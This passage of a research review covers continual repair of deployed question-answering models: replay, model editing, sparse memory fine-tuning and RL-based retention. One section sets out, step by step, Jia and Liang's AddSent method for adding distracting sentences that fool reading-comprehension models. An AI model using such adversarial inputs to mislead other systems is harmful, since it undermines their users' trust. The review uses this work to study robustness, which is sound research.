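Accuracy on SearchQA more than triples after only 2,000 examples. The model is probably learning what SearchQA's passages look like and what form its answers take, since its reading ability is unlikely to have tripled. Kamath and colleagues also checked a sample of 100 confident "errors" on TriviaQA by hand. In 62% of them, the model had given a valid alternative answer or picked a span of text slightly different from the one in the answer key. CMR also counts such answers as errors, and training on them would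 mostly teach the model how a dataset's annotators mark their answers. That is useful if the same dataset comes back, but much less useful on other datasets.

An earlier experiment shows how narrow a repair can be. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked systems trained on SQuAD by adding a distracting sentence to the end of each passage. Their main attack, AddSent, works as follows:

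1. Change key words in the question, so that a sentence built from it can't contradict the right answer.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as another person's name.
3. Combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and filter out bad sentences, then use whichever remaining sentence produces the model's worst answer.

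For a question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, for instance, the added sentence said that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. One system changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. The average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

To try to repair the weakness, Jia and Liang then trained a system called BiDAF from scratch on the original training examples together with altered copies. Each copy contained a distracting sentence, generated using only the first three steps to save money. To test the repair, they also built a modified attack that used different fake answers and put the distracting sentence at the start of the passage. The table gives F1 scores.

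| Test | Original training | With adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified attack | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained system regained almost all of its performance on the original attack but hardly any on the modified one. Jia and Liang concluded that it had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

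The paper predates CMR and doesn't discuss repeated repair, but the same risk applies. If errors from one source share some incidental feature, a model can fix them by exploiting it. Held-out questions from the same source will share that feature, so the held-out score will also rise. A CMR stream should be less vulnerable than this experiment because its errors come from several sources. The result is still a good reason to test each repair on inputs where the suspected shortcut fails.

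### More rounds and more varied errors

One possible remedy is to keep going, so that later errors expose the shortcuts behind earlier repairs. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested this over 20 rounds. Jia was one of the four authors. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage. Crowdworkers wrote statements about ten passages under one of three conditions:

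- with no model to test them on
- with a fixed model, and a bonus for each valid statement that fooled it
- with the same bonus, but against a model that the researchers updated after every round on all the data collected so far

Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and other workers checked the labels. The team then trained models on each dataset and tested them on about 1,000 statements that experts had written about the same ten passages without a model in the loop.

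Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but by round 20 the data written against the updated model gave better results. The model trained on that data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, and reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for humans. It also did significantly better than the model trained on data from the fixed-model group. The statements written against the updated model were more varied, and their grammar grew more complex over the rounds.

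These results are encouraging for CMR, which also refines each new version of a model using its current mistakes. They also suggest that errors can be worth keeping when an operator replaces the model. The same data helped ALBERT, a different language model, which reached 85.8% with data from the updated-model group and 83.1% with ordinary data.

But the improvement didn't extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside test sets, models from all three groups scored about the same as the model the team had started with. One set, HANS, targets shortcuts such as assuming that a statement follows from a passage because it repeats the same words. The expert test therefore has much the same limit as CMR's held-out score, because its new statements were about the same passages. Ten passages is very few, and Wallace and colleagues call for experiments with more.

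CMR's errors may also be less varied. Wallace and colleagues paid people to look for new weaknesses, and those people could change tactics as the model improved. In Lin and colleagues' stream, nobody is trying to fool the model, and its weaknesses don't affect which questions arrive, although they call the stream "naturally evolving and adversarial".

### Declining to answer

A model that can't yet handle a new source could at least avoid giving confident wrong answers, which was the main subject of Kamath and colleagues' paper. They tested systems on an equal mix of questions from SQuAD and an unfamiliar dataset, and measured coverage, the share of questions a system could answer while keeping 80% of its answers correct.

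The simplest policy is to abstain when the model assigns a low probability to its best answer. It works badly on mixed data because the model is overconfident about unfamiliar questions. When BERT gave its answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets.

Kamath and colleagues instead trained a calibrator, a small separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It uses seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Its training data were 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the other datasets, always different from the dataset in the test. They averaged the results over all 20 pairings of a known dataset with an unknown one:

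| System | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 48.2% |
| Model retrained with the known dataset, using its own probabilities | 51.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known dataset | 56.1% |

So when the next source is unknown, examples from a different source are more useful for teaching a system when to abstain than for retraining the model. Retraining works better if the examples come from the source that appears in the test. Its error, averaged across all levels of coverage, was then 16.35, compared with 17.87 for the calibrator.

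Kamath and colleagues don't discuss continual repair, but their results suggest that retraining on errors suits sources that keep coming back, as they do in CMR streams, while abstaining suits sources the model hasn't met. The CMR benchmark can't measure the benefit of abstaining, because it scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. An operator who wanted to do both would also need to collect the model's correct answers, because a calibrator has to learn from those as well as from errors.

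### Jia's stated priorities

Jia's own statements from this period are about unfamiliar inputs in general. In the abstract of a May 2022 talk, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation*, Jia (2022) called language models "unreliable out-of-distribution" despite their impressive accuracy on familiar benchmarks. The talk covered building test sets from the rare end of a data distribution, combining neural networks with symbolic methods to answer questions about images, and using synthetic examples to help models recognise inputs from unknown categories. The abstract doesn't mention continual refinement.

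Jia's homepage in late 2025 mentions the CMR paper only in the publication list. The page's four research questions concern the scientific understanding of large language models, legal and policy issues, benchmarking, and complex reasoning. Under benchmarking, Jia writes "I have long advocated for benchmarking robustness" and cites the 2017 paper on adversarial examples, along with the 2020 paper on abstaining as work on uncertainty. The current topic closest to CMR is when language models retract wrong answers, which Jia presents as part of understanding how they work.

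## Other ways to repair a deployed model, compared with replay

Replay needs the original training data, which many operators don't have because they deploy a model that another company trained. It also updates all the model's weights repeatedly, and each update risks some forgetting. Model editing is meant to avoid both problems by making a targeted change to a trained model's behaviour without retraining it.

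### Storing corrections outside the weights

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, proposed a method that freezes the weights and keeps corrections in a table attached to one layer of the network. Each layer turns one list of numbers, called an activation, into another. Every entry in GRACE's table has three parts:

- a key, which is the activation that reached the layer when the model made an error
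- a value, which replaces the layer's output and makes the rest of the model give the right answer
- a radius, which sets how close a new activation must be to the key for the correction to apply

Let $h^{l-1}$ be the activation that reaches layer $l$, and $f^l$ the layer's ordinary computation. If $k$ is the nearest key, with value $v$ and radius $\epsilon$, and $d$ is the distance between two activations, the layer's output is

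$$h^l = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } d(h^{l-1}, k) < \epsilon \\ f^l(h^{l-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When a new error arrives with its correct answer, GRACE does one of three things:

1. If no existing key is close enough for the radii to overlap, it adds an entry with a standard starting radius and trains the new value for up to 100 steps.
2. If the radii overlap and the answers match, it widens the old entry's radius to cover the new error.
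3. If the radii overlap and the answers differ, it adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

Suppose the starting radius is 0.5 and a new error lies 0.8 from an existing key. The two radii add up to 1.0, which is more than 0.8, so the regions they cover overlap. If the answers match, the old radius grows to 1.0, and if they differ, both radii become 0.4.

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on a small T5 language model (60 million parameters) that answers questions without being given a passage. They made 1,000 edits in a row, using 200 questions with five phrasings each. The table gives F1 scores after the last edit.

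| Method | Original test questions | Edited questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | .72 | .31 |
| Fine-tuning | .56 | .82 |
| EWC | .51 | .82 |
| Periodic retraining on past edits | .27 | .99 |
| Defer (a small network decides when to override the model) | .72 | .31 |
| GRACE | .69 | .96 |

GRACE has the best balance, and it needed only 137 entries for the 1,000 edits. Defer's scores are identical to the unedited model's, so it seems to have changed almost nothing.

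The test doesn't show that GRACE beats replay as CMR uses it. The retraining baseline replays past edits but no upstream data, so it's expected to forget the original questions. Lin and colleagues' offline model, whose training included some upstream data, scored 83.78% on upstream questions, 3.5 points above the frozen model. The baselines in the GRACE test also tune only one layer, on one example at a time.

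Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee retention either. In a second experiment, Hartvigsen and colleagues trained a classifier on older US Supreme Court cases and corrected its errors on later ones. This setup is closer to CMR, because the errors come from a real shift over time. Accuracy on the retention set was .99 before editing and .81 after GRACE's edits. Since the weights never changed, the stored corrections must have overridden answers that were already right. GRACE still retained more accuracy than fine-tuning (.52) and periodic retraining (.67).

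A larger radius applies a correction to more rephrasings, but also to more unrelated inputs. The generalization tests use new phrasings of questions that GRACE has already corrected, whereas CMR's held-out score uses entirely new questions. GRACE would probably gain little on that score, because each entry pushes the model towards one stored answer, and in extractive question answering the right answer depends on the passage. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that correcting a model's answer about the latest pandemic won't change its answer about the one before.

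With GRACE, an operator can inspect the table and undo a single correction, which is very hard after fine-tuning. The edited T5 model took 1.32 times as long to answer as the unedited one, and this slowdown stayed flat as the table grew to about 4,500 entries.

### A disputed reading of the 2022 results

Hartvigsen and colleagues cite the CMR paper as evidence against continual learning. They say the paper found that EWC, experience replay and MIR help a model remember some previous inputs but quickly lose performance on earlier tasks.

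Lin and colleagues' results support this for plain fine-tuning and largely for EWC, but contradict it for replay, which kept upstream accuracy within three points of the frozen model's when it ran at every step. A better objection to replay is that it had full access to the original training set, which GRACE doesn't need.

### Predicting what a repair will break

An operator who does have the training data still has to choose which examples to replay. Jin and Ren trained a separate model to predict which old answers a repair will break, so that the system can replay those examples. Ren also co-wrote the CMR paper.

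They started from a puzzling case in which correcting a language model's answer to a question about research methods made it wrongly decide that two questions about losing weight quickly were not duplicates. This happened because the repair sharply lowered the model's scores for "not" and "duplicates" as possible next words on the research question, where neither was a likely choice, and a small part of that change carried over to the weight-loss example. There, "duplicates" had scored 0.07 higher than "not" before the repair, and it scored 0.07 lower afterward.

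The most successful predictor works as follows:

1. Make many trial repairs, one at a time, and record which upstream examples the model then gets wrong.
2. Train an encoder that turns each example into a list of numbers, so that the inner product of a repair and an upstream example indicates whether the repair will break it.
3. Add a term for how often each upstream example broke in the trials.
4. When a new error arrives, score all the upstream examples using stored encodings, and replay the ones most at risk.

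Jin and Ren then fixed errors one after another and measured the percentage fall in upstream accuracy, relative to its starting level. BART0 and FLAN-T5 are versions of BART and T5 trained to follow instructions for many tasks. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest frozen.

| Model and weights trained | Plain fine-tuning | Random replay | MIR | Replay of predicted examples | Replay of examples actually forgotten |
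|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, all | 9.27 | 5.77 | 5.02 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| FLAN-T5 large, LoRA | 5.46 | 3.27 | 2.66 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| FLAN-T5 large, all | 3.30 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 4.38 | 1.91 | 1.68 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Lin and colleagues had hoped that better selection would make replay more effective. These results suggest that it does, but that MIR is a poor way to select. Jin and Ren suspect that MIR barely beats random replay because a repair breaks only 1% to 10% of upstream examples and MIR searches a small pool for them. At 5%, a pool of 256 would contain about 13 broken examples, too few to fill CMR's 32 replay places. A pool of 1,024 would contain about 51, yet MIR did no better with it in CMR, so pool size may not be the whole explanation.

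A simpler method, replaying the examples that broke most often in the trials, cut the loss to 0.63% on FLAN-T5 large with all weights trained, almost as low as with the full predictor. On BART0 it cut the loss only to 4.65%.

The predictor is less reliable on unfamiliar data. On BART0, its F1 score for spotting forgotten examples was about 75 for repairs from tasks it had trained on and 50 for repairs from new tasks, compared with 46 for the simple count. It also misses more forgotten examples as repairs accumulate. The experiment uses real errors on tasks outside the model's training, but Jin and Ren collected them from the original model in advance, whereas in CMR the errors change as the model changes.

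### Updating facts at scale

Work since 2025 has moved to larger models and much longer sequences of updates. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025), Thede, Roth and colleagues built WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions and answers about facts that changed or first appeared in Wikidata between February and July 2024. They updated five language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in eight batches. Hartvigsen was a co-author, but the study didn't test GRACE.

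In a detailed test on Llama 2, ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite selected weights, broke down within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which keeps the edited weights separate, lasted longer but had lost nearly all its gains by 10,000 edits. Retrieval did far better. It stores each question with its answer and gives the model the two closest matches when a new question arrives. It was almost perfectly accurate on the original wording and 78.64% accurate on rephrased questions, but it took up to twice as long to run. It barely helped with questions that required combining two facts.

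Among methods that added no running time, LoRA outperformed the specialized editors but eventually lost its updates. Blending the new LoRA weights with the old ones after each batch prevented most of this loss, and after about 100,000 edits the blended version outperformed ordinary LoRA.

Newer editors have made part of this verdict outdated. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that scores for MEMIT and another editor, AlphaEdit, often fall to near zero over long sequences, but that UltraEdit and the paper's own StableEdit still work after 500,000 WikiBigEdit updates. StableEdit scored higher than UltraEdit on every measure with all four models. The comparison at 500,000 edits doesn't include retrieval.

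Editing methods must also leave a model's unrelated abilities intact. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) tracked general knowledge, mathematics and coding while making 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. With AlphaEdit, these abilities held up well at first but later declined. The paper's own method, RLSEdit, preserved them better throughout.

These experiments update facts from a prepared list instead of collecting each model's errors as it runs. Most WikiBigEdit questions would count as errors, since the models got 82% of them wrong before any update. But a stored fact is much better suited to answering a question about who holds an office than to correcting a CMR error, where the model has misread a passage.

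### Training only a few memory slots

Wen-tau Yih, another CMR author, later worked with Jessy Lin, Zettlemoyer and others on a way to avoid replay. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), they argue that replay becomes inefficient as a model gains experience, because there is more and more to replay. Modern models also go through several rounds of training, which makes it harder to choose what to replay.

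Their model replaces part of one layer with a million memory slots, of which each word uses only a few. For each batch of new text, the method counts how often the model uses each slot and trains only the slots with the highest scores:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the new batch uses slot $i$, $B$ is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero, because $\log(1001/1001) = 0$. For a slot that only nine batches use, the logarithm is about 4.6. The method favours slots that the new batch uses often and ordinary text rarely uses. It needs a record of past slot use, but doesn't need to train on the old text again.

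Jessy Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 TriviaQA facts, one at a time, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its F1 score on Natural Questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The test is especially hard on ordinary fine-tuning because every batch contains 64 versions of the same fact. CMR's batches of varied errors caused much less forgetting. The facts also come from a fixed list rather than from the model's own mistakes.

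The original method requires a model with memory layers from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to existing models and again reports minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged mathematical reasoning. *Delta N-gram* (2026) freezes the main network and writes new information into a removable patch on a memory table. In an earlier comparison by the same group, updating only such a table changed the model's internal representations of mathematical text by 26%, compared with 64% to 97% for LoRA, though these figures don't measure lost accuracy.

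### Learning from the model's own answers

The CMR methods all use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers it is given. In online reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on new tasks. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. "Loss" is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, so a negative number is an improvement.

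| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | RL: gain | RL: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to training on the model's own current answers. In supervised training, the model forgot much less when they had it generate fresh answers before each pass through the data and kept only the correct ones.

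Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same advantage on mathematics, science and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, using the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

This KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, changes in the weights, adjusted for importance much as in EWC, accounted for only 58%. That may be one reason EWC protected upstream knowledge so weakly in CMR. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than RL when the researchers chose correct labels that required the smallest change in the model's answers. However, Chen and colleagues found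 that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found that standard RL still caused catastrophic forgetting when they trained models that handle both images and text on a varied sequence of reasoning tasks. They argue that the usual penalty limits changes on the current task, while forgetting comes from changes on earlier ones. Their replacement penalty targets those earlier tasks without replaying data.

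These studies train on chosen tasks, not on a stream of errors. RL would be harder in CMR, because every training question is one the model has just got wrong. If the model never produces the right answer on further attempts, RL has nothing to reward. RL would more easily repair errors where the model came close to the right answer.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses supplied answers as worked examples. The method puts an example in the prompt of a copy of the model, then trains the model to match that copy's behaviour without the example. Models trained this way learned new tasks better than with supervised fine-tuning and forgot substantially less. CMR's corrected answers could serve as the examples, although the study doesn't use an error stream.

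*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) disputes the size of self-distillation's advantage, finding supervised fine-tuning highly competitive when researchers choose the training settings with retention in mind. Choosing settings only for gains on the new task can cause severe forgetting with either method. Careful tuning may narrow the gap between the methods, but it didn't remove the need for protection against forgetting in CMR. Lin and colleagues tuned for an overall score that included retention, and continual fine-tuning still lost 14 points of upstream accuracy.

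### Learning during deployment

Some of the newest work returns to models that learn while deployed, and it still uses replay. *CLaaS* (2026) replays experience that a model gathers in deployment and uses it for RL updates. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) condenses a data stream into a few examples that carry the training signal of everything seen so far. It keeps a continuously updated replay memory and needs no labels. On average across five text-classification datasets, it beat every competing method.

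*Learning through Discernment* (2026) comes closest to CMR's original setting. A small model learns from its own daily work and from user feedback, and a judge decides which experiences it trains on. This removes CMR's assumption that someone labels every error correctly, but the judge can also make mistakes. The paper cites earlier findings that language models acting as judges have systematic biases, and that training a model on its own outputs can degrade the model over generations.
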